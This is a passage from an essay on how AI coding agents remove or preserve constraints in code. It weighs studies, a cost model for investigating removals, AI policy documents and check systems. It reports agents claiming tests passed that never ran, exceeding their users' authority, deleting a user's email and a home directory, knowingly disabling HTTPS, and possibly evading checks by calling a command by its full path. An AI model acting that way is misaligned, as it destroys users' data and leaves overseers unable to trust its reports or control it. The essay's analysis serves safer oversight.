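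In one case, a program logged a warning whenever it couldn't find Conscrypt, a security component. Developers removed the warning because Conscrypt is normally absent when the program runs on standard Java instead of Android. Claude Code kept that warning and removed messages from the Android version checks instead. OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash removed the warning, as the developers had. The developers had explained their reason in a discussion that neither agent had access to.

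Yuan and colleagues caution that the developers' choice isn't the only reasonable one, so some of these apparent mistakes may be defensible. They also found that Claude Code's share of exact matches rose from 26.1% to 42.4% when it had commit messages and discussions. But these texts came from the removal itself, so the improvement doesn't show that knowing why somebody first added the logging would help.

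### Following an outdated instruction file

When a project's instruction file conflicts with its code, agents usually follow the file. Mohammadi and colleagues saw this in all 39 trials that set a written standard against working code, including trials where the standard called for worse code. They had not planned this comparison, and they didn't establish why the agents did this.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* builds on that finding with 40 small Python projects. In each project, the instruction file specifies one convention and the code consistently uses another. For example, the file might require `print` for progress messages although every module uses a logging library. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. Each agent attempted every project twice with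 one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in all.

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 runs. In the 20 runs where Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The researchers then restored each project's original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

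The study attributes this to how agents receive the two sources. The agent's software presents the instruction file to the model as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. As a side effect, the model gives an outdated line in the instruction file more authority than the code it once described.

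The extra sentence is an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. Adding this sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

In all of these projects the code was right and the file was out of date, so the experiment can't show how the extra sentence affects an agent when the file is right. Suppose the retailer's instruction file correctly limits payment requests to 40 a second, but last week somebody added a refund function that sends 60. An agent given the extra sentence and asked to write a third function may treat 60 as the project's convention and copy the mistake. It should also report the inconsistency, but that helps only if somebody reads the report before the next sale. Such cases are not rare, since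 more than half of the disagreements iComment found between comments and code were bugs in the code.

The study itself distinguishes rules from descriptions. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and a developer who skips the tests hasn't shown that the rule is obsolete. The payment limit is also a rule, so a function that exceeds it is more likely to contain a bug than to reflect a change in company policy. The sentence would be safer if it gave existing code precedence only over descriptions and had the agent refer conflicts over limits and permissions to whoever owns them.

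The 90.1% also applies to a particular kind of instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared real instruction files with agents' commits in the same projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they never followed.

### Getting past a failing test

A failing test is an easy constraint to remove, because an agent can delete the test, skip it, or change its expected result. Suppose a test checks that the payment service sends no more than 40 requests a second. If an agent raises the limit to 60, the test fails, and changing 40 to 60 in the test makes it pass. That edit is correct if the payments manager has approved the new limit, but otherwise it removes the last sign that anyone wanted the old limit.

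If an agent changes the tests along with the code, its own copy of the tests may pass and hide the damage. In the instruction-file experiment, the researchers therefore restored the original tests before running them. In one project, Codex had replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain text, as the outdated file required, and the original tests could no longer load `Column`.

An agent can also get around a test by not running it. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 1 of 25 unprompted runs, compared with 23 of 25 for GPT-5.5. Some agents wrote that all tests had passed when their command logs showed no such run. After one message about the omission, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in all 27 runs that had skipped them, so it had been able to run them from the start.

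Neither experiment measures how often agents deliberately delete or weaken a failing test, but they do suggest an easy precaution, which is to run the tests from before the agent's change as well as the agent's version. A person can then look at any test that passes only in the new version and check whether the owner of the behaviour agreed to the change.

### Losing rules that the code only implies

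An agent can also remove a constraint by leaving it out when rewriting a program. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had an agent translate 12 features of a shopping mall management program from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, into C#. In April 2026, they gave Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 one attempt at each feature, with no human help.

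Alves, who maintains the old program, had listed 160 rules and 171 database operations in its code. The new code reproduced 110 of the rules and 121 of the operations, or 70% overall. It reproduced 92% of the items in the simplest features and 47% in the most complex.

The agent generally preserved rules that the old code stated as explicit validations, but it often lost conditions hidden in a query, a setting or the code behind a form. For example, it dropped the condition `IdMarca > 0`, which the old program used to leave invalid records out of its list of brands. It also lost a rule that prevented users from deleting certain codes, one of which the program loaded from its database at startup.

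Some of the losses were more serious. When a company used approval levels for purchases, the old program emailed the people who could approve a request and kept it pending until they did. The new program saved the request and contacted nobody. In another feature, the agent wrote a check that no two mobile devices share an identification number, but the new program never called it. Someone searching the code for that rule would find it and might reasonably conclude that it was in force.

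The location of a rule seems to have mattered more than the size of the feature. The agent preserved four of the six rules in the brand feature, which has 926 lines, and 11 of the 12 in price negotiation, which has 4,158. It did better on price negotiation because the old developers had kept those rules together in the program's main classes. The agent had access to all the relevant files in both cases.

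These results come from a single system, and the distinction between explicit and implicit rules rests on the researchers' reading of individual failures. Their count of surviving rules is more reliable because a second engineer judged the same 160 rules and agreed on 149. Losses like these are hard to catch in review. When an agent deletes a check from an existing file, the diff shows the deleted line, but in a translation every line is new, so the diff doesn't show the missing approval step. Alves found the gaps because he had listed the old program's rules and could look for each one in the new code.

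### Whether agents keep too much

Some programmers have the opposite complaint. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a blog post from Perhaps worth considering, describes agents that assume all existing code is there for a reason. In its example, a developer tries to replace a feature they added only the day before, and the agent adds a fallback that keeps the old behaviour available. In later sessions, the agent has no memory of how new the feature was, so it preserves the fallback too, and the restrictions pile up.

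An agent that keeps everything without checking skips the investigation Chesterton asks for, although the post describes this as following Chesterton's fence. In this example the investigation would take seconds, because `git log` shows that the feature is a day old.

The post describes one person's experience and gives no counts. The closest measurement is the log study, where even agents told to remove logging left in some that the developers had removed. Agents' pull requests also tend to delete less code than people's do. Neither result measures how often an agent adds an unnecessary fallback to code that nobody asked it to preserve.

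The complaint is consistent with the evidence that agents delete too much. An agent told to delete a file will delete something, perhaps the wrong thing, while an agent told to add a feature can finish without removing anything. The wording of the task may therefore affect which mistake an agent makes, but no experiment described here tested this by varying the wording.

An agent may also have good reason to add a fallback when it can't tell whether anyone uses the old version. If the retailer renames its `max_requests_per_second` setting, other programs may still look for the old name, and the repository may not show whether any do. A developer who knows that nobody has used the old name yet can prevent the fallback by saying so in the request.

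## How much investigation a removal warrants

Searching the history, running a trial and writing to an owner all take time, and not every constraint warrants it. An hour investigating a check that limits page titles to 60 characters is probably wasted, while an hour on the payment limit might prevent a suspension. A small calculation can separate such cases. The one below is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has fitted it to real removals.

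### Keep, remove or investigate

Let p be the probability that the constraint is live, B the benefit of removing it, and L the loss from removing it while it is live. L must exceed B, since otherwise removal would be worthwhile even if the constraint were live. Investigating takes effort c and has probability r of settling whether the constraint is live.

Keeping the constraint changes nothing, so keeping it is worth 0. Removing it immediately gains a benefit B but has a probability p of causing a loss L, so removing it is worth B − pL on average.

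An engineer who investigates and gets an answer will remove the constraint only if it is dead. The chance of that is 1 − p, so an answer is worth (1 − p)B on average. If she gets no answer, she is back where she started and takes the better of keeping and removing, which is worth max(0, B − pL). Investigation is therefore worth:

r(1 − p)B + (1 − r) max(0, B − pL) − c

Without investigating, she would have had max(0, B − pL). Subtracting this shows what investigation adds, and it pays when:

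c < r[(1 − p)B − max(0, B − pL)]

For the payment limit, suppose that the queue is only a minor nuisance and that, in hours of an engineer's time, B = 10, L = 500 and c = 1, with p = 0.1 and r = 0.6. This value of r is slightly optimistic, because Sun and colleagues found the need behind only 54% of the changes they studied. Removing the limit at once is worth 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −40, so keeping it is better. Investigating is worth 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4, which is better still.

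Investigation can be worthwhile even when removal already looks like a good bet. If p is only 1%, deleting the limit is worth 5 on average, but searching for an hour first adds about 1.9 by reducing the remaining risk. For the page titles, suppose L is 12 and the other figures are the same. Removal is then worth 8.8, and an hour's search could add only 0.12 before counting the hour spent, so the engineer should delete the check and put it back if somebody complains.

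In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar rule, which compared the expected gain from asking the user a question with the effort of answering it. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

### Adding a trial removal

Suppose a trial has a chance q of revealing a live constraint, at a loss of s. If the constraint is dead, the trial reveals nothing and the engineer deletes it, gaining B. If it is live, she either finds out, loses s and restores it, or misses the problem and deletes it, which is worth B − L. The trial is therefore worth:

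(1 − p)B + p[−qs + (1 − q)(B − L)]

Let s be 5 for the payment limit, on the assumption that the processor sends a warning before it suspends anyone. The waiting-time formula for staged removal gives a three-month trial a q of about 0.95 if the limit matters once a month and 0.22 if it matters once a year.

| Choice | Limit matters monthly | Limit matters yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove at once | −40 | −40 |
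| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate, and keep the limit if there is no answer | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Run a three-month trial | 6.1 | −29 |
| Investigate, and run the trial if there is no answer | 6.8 | −7 |

Investigation suits rarely relevant constraints better than a trial does, because a short trial can miss a yearly event, while a contract or an old commit can reveal it as easily as a monthly one. With these figures, a three-month trial is better than keeping the limit only if the limit matters at least once every seven weeks or so. For the trial to be better than investigation, the limit must matter at least once about every five weeks.

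The table also shows that investigating before a trial can be worthwhile even when the trial would be worthwhile without it. The search takes an hour, and if it finds the contract, the engineer avoids the risk that the trial misses something.

This all assumes that the processor warns shops before suspending them. If it doesn't, the trial causes the loss it was meant to prevent. With s at 500, the trial is worth about −41 even if the limit matters monthly, so the engineer might as well delete the line.

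### Option value

Economists worked out the general argument in the 1970s for projects such as clearing a forest. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) considered irreversible projects with uncertain consequences. If more information is coming, waiting has an extra benefit, because the decision-maker can still choose whether to proceed once the information arrives. Economists call this benefit option value or quasi-option value.

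The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be kept or cleared for farming. Clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. Someone who had to settle the later choice today would keep the forest, for an average of 190. Waiting for the answer raises the average to 230, because they could then keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't. The option value is the difference, 40.

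Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this as E[max] − max[E], the average result of choosing after learning the answer minus the best average result of choosing before learning it. The bracket in the investigation formula has the same form. For the payment limit, the bracket is 9 − 0, so a fully reliable answer would be worth nine hours of work.

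Fisher points out that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, so option value is not a general argument for delay. If a team leaves an unexplained limit in place for a year without investigating it, customers queue for another year and the team learns nothing. Option value doesn't rule out irreversible steps either. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that going ahead now is right if the expected net benefit exceeds the value of learning plus the value of being able to act later.

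*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes learning by research from learning by carrying out the project. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil. For a constraint, searching the version history is research, while a trial removal carries out part of the project. When only the project can provide the information, the case for doing some of it gets stronger. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual argument for caution can then disappear.

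Fisher and Hanemann add that it matters how much of a project must be carried out before anything can be learned from it. The payment limit is hard to test safely, because a small trial stays below the processor's ceiling and a large one may get the account suspended.

People do seem to respond to the prospect of learning more. In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), participants who expected better information later took less irreversible positions at the start. It is less clear how much option value changes real decisions. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, it mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forests' benefits. Something similar is probably true of constraints, where a bad estimate of L can easily matter more than any refinement of the formula.

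### When the estimates are wrong

An engineer might put the chance that the payment limit is live at 5% or at 30%, and she has no record of similar limits to check her estimate against. Agents may be worse at this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that a finished patch was correct, for 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its patches were correct. Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61%, and 27% were correct. The agents gave lower estimates when told to look for bugs first, but GPT's fell about as much for good patches as for bad ones. Newer models may judge better, and judging a patch isn't the same as judging a constraint, but an agent that thinks a line is safe to delete is making much the same kind of judgement about its own work.

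The value of r depends on what the records can show as well as on how hard anyone looks. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. In one version, the search displayed one reservation but reported that there were two. Of 36 older agents, 23 still went ahead in more than half of their runs, while the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never went ahead. But when the search returned one reservation with no hint of another, the newest models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. Similarly, an engineer may search an incomplete copy of the version history with no sign that anything is missing.

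An investigation can also produce a wrong answer, which the formula doesn't account for. In the payment case, mistaking live limits for dead ones would cancel the whole gain of 4.4 if it happened with about 15% of the live limits on which the search gave an answer.

An agent may leave out most of L because the harm falls outside its task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for this. Its coding agents completed over 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm the tests checked for. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting every file in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. If an agent put L below about 27 in the payment case, the formula would favor deleting the limit without investigating.

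An agent may remove a constraint even when it foresees the loss, and a better formula for how much to investigate can't prevent that. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent was falsely accused of getting its work wrong. It recognised that deleting a setting would disable HTTPS, which encrypts a website's traffic, and deleted it anyway.

People can estimate L correctly and still ignore it when somebody else will bear the loss. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that private decision-makers make more irreversible investments than is best for society. If a developer would bear 1% of the loss from a suspension, her own L is 5, and deleting the limit looks worth 9.5 to her. The payments manager, who would have to deal with the suspension, is a better person to estimate L. Sometimes the person at risk isn't involved at all. Zhao and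 colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned that customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

Making a removal easy to undo should lower L, but only if people find out there is something to undo. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the older agents a way to reverse their actions, and those that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that went ahead despite a reported second record, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs.

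The formula also treats each removal separately. Suppose an agent deletes 100 limits because all the tests pass without them, and each has a 0.2% chance of being live. Checking any one of them isn't worth an hour. If the chances were independent, it would be very unusual for even three of the limits to be live. But the agent may be relying on the same assumption for all of them, that the test servers behave like the real ones. Then there is a 0.2% chance that all 100 are live, and the company might have to cope with 100 failures at once. An hour spent checking the assumption is worth about 59 hours across the batch.

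Asking several models for a second opinion doesn't remove this risk, because they can make the same mistake. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether an attempt at each task would succeed before any work began. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Rules that survive poor estimates

The decision to do a short search hardly depends on p. With the other figures unchanged, an hour's investigation of the payment limit is worthwhile for any p between about 0.3% and 83%. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know whether p is 5% or 30%, and an agent that is overconfident by a factor of ten would still be right to investigate.

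The bracket in the formula can never exceed (1 − p)B, so no investigation is worth more than the benefit of removal, however large the possible loss. If deleting the limit would save ten hours of work, nobody should spend eleven hours finding out whether it is safe. If the search finds nothing, a very large L is a reason to keep the constraint, but not to keep searching. This roughly answers a question that Chesterton left open, how long the reformer has to keep thinking. The rule is also practical because the person who wants a constraint gone can usually estimate B much better than p or L; for the payment limit, she can measure the queue.

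The choice after a failed search is more sensitive to mistakes in p. Suppose an engineer believes that p is 1%, searches for an hour and finds nothing. Under the formula, she should delete the limit, for an expected gain of 5. If p is really 10%, deleting it has an expected loss of 40. Keeping the limit gives up the gain of 5 if she was right and avoids the loss of 40 if she was wrong. When the possible loss is large and hard to reverse, a search that finds nothing shouldn't count as permission to delete. She can instead ask the owner, or run a trial if the limit matters often enough and restoring it would stop the harm.

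It would be a mistake to turn this into a rule of always avoiding the worst case. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* reworks the economists' theory for a decision-maker who knows no probabilities and compares the worst outcomes, with broadly similar results. Applied strictly to the payment limit, that method would rule out even the hour's search, because at worst the search wastes an hour, while keeping the limit has a value of 0 in the formula. That 0 is only the baseline for measuring the other options. Customers still have to wait, and if the queue grows, B rises and a second, longer search may become worthwhile.

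## Which practices agents should be required to follow

A short search for the purpose of a constraint is usually worthwhile, even when the estimates behind the decision are poor. But a company that requires the search must also be able to tell when an agent has skipped it. Agents can write convincing paperwork with almost no effort, so a requirement that only produces text may achieve very little.

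### The practices compared

The table compares five practices by the resources they require, whether someone other than the agent can check them, how strong the evidence is that they prevent wrongful removals, and how easily an agent can appear to follow them without actually doing so.

| Duty | Cost | Can a third party check it? | Evidence of prevention | Compliance on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
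| Search the history before a removal | Seconds or minutes | The log shows the commands, but not what the agent made of the results | Weak, mostly single cases | Easy |
| Write a reason for each removal | A few lines | Software can check that a reason exists, but a person has to judge it | No measurements for software | Very easy |
| Give a reason and an expiry condition for each constraint the agent adds | A few lines | As above, though a person can test a specific condition | Indirect, from one experiment on instruction files | Easy |
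| Remove in stages | Little work, but days or months of waiting | Yes, from the dates and settings of the flag | Good in principle, but no published error rates | Harder, though a trial can be too short to show anything |
| Refer the decision to the owner | Little for the agent, several minutes for the owner | Yes, if the agent can't edit the owner's reply | Mixed | Easy, with a vague question or the wrong person |

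The wording of a requirement can make empty compliance harder. An agent told to "check the history" can run `git blame` and ignore the output. If it must name the commit that introduced the constraint and quote the sentence that gives its purpose, a reviewer can check the quotation in seconds. The agent must also be allowed to answer "I found no reason, and these are the searches I ran", because nearly half of the changes that Sun and colleagues studied had no recorded need, and an agent that must always supply a reason will sometimes invent one.

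Writing down the reason for a removal probably prevents few mistakes at the time, because an agent that wrongly believes the payment limit no longer applies will write that down as its reason. The reason becomes useful later, when the processor suspends the account and an engineer looks through recent changes for the cause. It helps her most if it states the assumption that the removal depends on, such as "we assume that the processor no longer has a ceiling", which she can check with one phone call.

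The case for making agents explain the constraints they add is stronger. An agent that adds a fallback for yesterday's feature has the reason in its context, and may be the only one that ever does. One line, such as "remove when no program uses the old setting name", saves every later reader from having to search for the reason. It also helps people remove obsolete constraints, whereas most requirements on removal slow that down. An agent could write only "for safety", but a reviewer can reject any condition that nobody could check. Meeting the condition should normally prompt a review rather than switch the constraint off, for the same reason that the payment limit shouldn't lapse during a sale.

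Staging is the hardest of the five practices to fake, because the flag system records when a trial began and how many customers it covered. But an agent could still choose too short a trial, and some constraints, including the payment limit, can't be removed safely in stages.

Written policies made Pochampally's models escalate correctly in simple cases, but escalation also depends on human attention, and people who see many approval requests soon stop reading them closely. It therefore makes sense to require the search and the two kinds of written reason for every constraint, and to reserve staging and escalation for removals that could do real damage.

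### How strict the duties should be

One view is that an agent should have the same duties as a human colleague. Deleting the payment limit does the same harm whether a person or an agent does it, and courts already judge a repeal by its reasons, regardless of what drafted them. Separate rules for agents also work only if a team knows which changes came from agents. Yang and colleagues found that agents often fail to disclose this even where a project requires it, so the changes that most need strict rules could escape them.

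But most of a human colleague's duties are unwritten. Engineers remember the last suspension and worry about causing another without being told to, while an agent in a fresh session does neither. Supporters of equal duties can reply that the company should write the missing duties down for everybody. That would help the engineers too, but it would give them extra work because of the agents' weaknesses. A two-minute form for each removal is no burden to an agent, but it would annoy the engineers, who will soon fill it in without thinking.

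Other people would hold agents to stricter duties, because agents act fast, at scale and without liability. Many companies run the same few models, so one bad habit can cause the same wrongful removal across those companies in the same week. An agent also can't lose its job or pay damages, so fear of the consequences doesn't restrain it as it does an engineer. Stricter duties also add little delay when the agent does the work, since it can read 40 old commits in a minute or two.

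Strict rules take up a lot of owners' time if they require agents to ask before removing any constraint. If a company runs 20 agents and each sends 15 requests a day, owners who spend three minutes on each request will spend 15 hours a day answering, which is the work of two people. They will either stop reading the requests or stop replying, and if a constraint stays whenever nobody replies, obsolete constraints will become harder to remove. Agents therefore shouldn't have to ask about every constraint, but a company can still require them to search thoroughly, keep a full record and save a recoverable copy, since none of this takes any of an owner's time.

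A third approach sets stricter duties for removals that are harder to reverse or could affect more people. An agent could delete a check in a test copy after a brief search and a note. In production, it would have to remove the check in stages, if restoring it would repair any harm. If the harm would be permanent or affect outsiders, the agent would have to ask the owner. This follows the earlier calculation fairly closely, since permanent or widespread harm is a larger possible loss. Owners would also get few enough questions that they might read them.

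If the agent assigns the grade, though, the scheme depends on the same kind of judgement that failed at PocketOS. An agent can also split one large removal into a hundred small ones that each look harmless. The best answer is to take the grading away from the agent. Owners can list sensitive files and commands in advance, software can count removals across a whole task, and anything unlisted in production can default to the strict grade until somebody classifies it.

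That answer is good but incomplete. If only the edit is assessed, removing the payment limit would be classed as fully reversible, because the suspension would be left out. The scheme works here only if the strict default applies to `payments.conf` or the payments manager has put the file on the list, which requires her to know that the limit matters. Even so, graded duties seem the most defensible of the three, as long as the search and the written reasons are required at every grade.

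### What developers and governments already ask

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents to the spec in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches and disrupt as little as possible.

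OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the control of side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on conflicts between goals. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a user can now explicitly override this principle, whereas it used to be a root-level principle, which nobody could override in a conversation. He regrets the change but relays the view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. It still matters who the user is, because a developer who tells an agent not to worry about side effects may be waiving a protection that belongs to the payments manager.

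thezvi reports other additions that apply more directly to constraints. Under these, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. It also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the new examples. In one, an agent may pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. In another, a user wants $150 in flight-change fees cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

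In OpenAI's example closest to Chesterton's fence, a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check whether they want an exception, but if they order cupcakes for their child's class, it should place the order without asking. So OpenAI wants the model to apply a constraint according to its purpose. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with real friction before they can lift their own rule. The guidance concerns instructions that somebody gives the model. A number in a settings file isn't one, and nobody is there to explain what it was for.

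OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. To measure adherence, OpenAI has had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, score sampled responses from 1 to 7, and takes the median of five scores. The company can use these scores to see whether its models are improving in general, but a retailer can't use them to check whether an agent followed the Spec when it made a particular edit to the payment service.

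In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. To avoid needless waiting, Claude should look for ways to keep its choices clear and reversible while it continues working. It should also be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand, and may report that it can't do a task as specified. More broadly, Anthropic describes Claude as a newcomer to a world it will often fail to understand, and wants it to respect what it inherits and not casually break or override it. This is closer to Chesterton's fence than anything else in these documents, but it describes a disposition, which a third party can't check.

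Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework in the same month for organisations that deploy agents. The authority advises them to limit an agent's tools and access before it starts, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also warns that people come to trust automated systems too much, and advises organisations to check that human oversight still works. This is close to the graded approach, with the deploying organisation assigning the grades.

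In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still gathering input in early 2026. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation invited comments on securing agents, including how well people can undo an agent's unwanted actions. In February, another part of NIST asked how to identify agents, limit what they may do, and keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intentions. A standard for such logs would make compliance with several of the duties in the table easier to check.

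OpenAI, Anthropic and Singapore all want an agent to ask a person in some situations, and OpenAI also wants it to disclose irreversible actions. None of them requires the agent to find out why a constraint exists before removing it, or to record the reason for the removal where a later reader will find it. An agent could obey all three by asking a developer for permission to delete a limit and deleting it when the developer agrees, even if neither knows what the limit was for.

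### Instructions, checks and infrastructure

A company can put a requirement in an agent's instructions, in a check that runs on each change, or in infrastructure that blocks some actions.

Instructions are the most flexible option, since a sentence can cover cases that nobody has listed. But an agent can ignore them, follow an outdated version, or lose them partway through a task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the agent OpenClaw on her email in February 2026. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's context. The agent began deleting, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.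 SmarterArticles also reports that in an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents in 19.2% of runs exceeded the authority their users had granted.

A check runs outside the model, so it can't drop out of the context. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns an instruction file into such checks. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps each rule's headings, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. A model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by type, and a coding agent then writes a small program to enforce it. For rules about commands, a wrapper runs in place of the real command and blocks forbidden uses. For rules about code, the program searches the source for a banned pattern. For rules about structure, it uses a map of which files load which. A few rules need judgement, such as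 a ban on using another component's stored data. For these, a model reads the change and issues a warning but doesn't block anything.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. Most of these bugs predate projects' use of instruction files, so a model wrote the files from each project's existing documentation and settings. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and worked with the file alone, with comments from a second model that had read the file, or with feedback from the checks. In the last two cases, it had up to five rounds to correct its work.

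| Setup | Patches with no violations | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| File and a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The violations that remained with ContextCov all concerned code patterns. None involved forbidden commands or the structure of the project.

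The 88.3% somewhat overstates the system's compliance, because the checks that measured compliance had also told the agent what to correct. The reviewing model's poor result also needs confirming. The paper reports identical figures for that setup, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, whether the checks or the reviewing model judged the patches, although the two disagree widely about the patches from the other setups. One set of figures may have been copied by mistake. The number of bugs fixed is a more independent measure, and it suggests that the checks at least did no harm. The agent fixed 13 more bugs with ContextCov than with the file alone (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three such comparisons without adjusting for their number, and a common adjustment would require a p-value below 0.017.

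ContextCov tests whether an agent obeys written rules, not whether it avoids wrongful removals. A check can enforce the rule "never raise the payment limit without the manager's approval" only if someone wrote it in the retailer's file. A team could add a general rule that any change deleting a test or a limit must name the commit that introduced it. Software could then verify that the commit exists and touched that line, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had understood the commit.

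Checks can also keep enforcing constraints that no longer apply. Sharma designed ContextCov to read ambiguous rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project. When people examined 384 of the violations it reported in existing code, about one in six was a false alarm. Sharma argues that developers can learn from a wrongly blocked action that a rule is outdated or too broad, which they wouldn't learn from an instruction file alone. This is true if a person sees the block. Sharma also suggests that the agent could propose a correction to the file. A team that allows this should make sure the agent can't approve its own proposal, because otherwise it could remove any constraint by editing the rule behind it.

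A determined agent could also bypass the command wrappers, such as by calling the real program by its full path. ContextCov assumes that the agent means well but makes mistakes. For a firmer guarantee, the company has to enforce the limit in infrastructure that the agent has no permission to change. For example, the storage service can let engineers reverse any deletion for 30 days, or the agent's token can lack permission to delete.

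An accident described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* shows why the protection should be kept out of the agent's reach. Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude to write a script to clean up the temporary files agents leave behind. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets such as his home directory, and the script correctly identified them as dangerous. But the test used the same variable name for the dangerous target and for its own leftovers, so when it cleaned up after itself, it deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other traces. A daily backup, which he didn't have, would have protected him whether or not Claude got the test right.

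| Where the duty sits | What it can guarantee | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing, though they make good behaviour more likely | That the agent reads, remembers or obeys them |
| Checks on each change | That a change meets conditions software can test | That a stated reason is true, or that the list of rules is complete |
| Infrastructure | That deleted data or settings can be restored for a set time | That restoring them undoes harm outside the system |

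Besides taking up storage, reversible deletion can conflict with legal duties to erase data. If a customer exercises her right to erasure under European data protection law, the company must permanently erase her records before long. Some person or program therefore needs permission to delete data permanently, and it should be a person or a program that does only this, not a general coding agent.

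### Who answers when the agent did everything required

Suppose the agent meets every duty. It searches the history, finds that the limit once protected an old database, records this and asks the payments manager, who approves the deletion. But neither of them knows about a clause in the processor's contract, and at the next sale the processor suspends the account.

The agent still can't answer for the result, because it has nothing to lose and no authority of its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information about fares that its website's chatbot had given a bereaved passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The retailer is similarly responsible to its customers for what the agent does, because it chose to use the agent.

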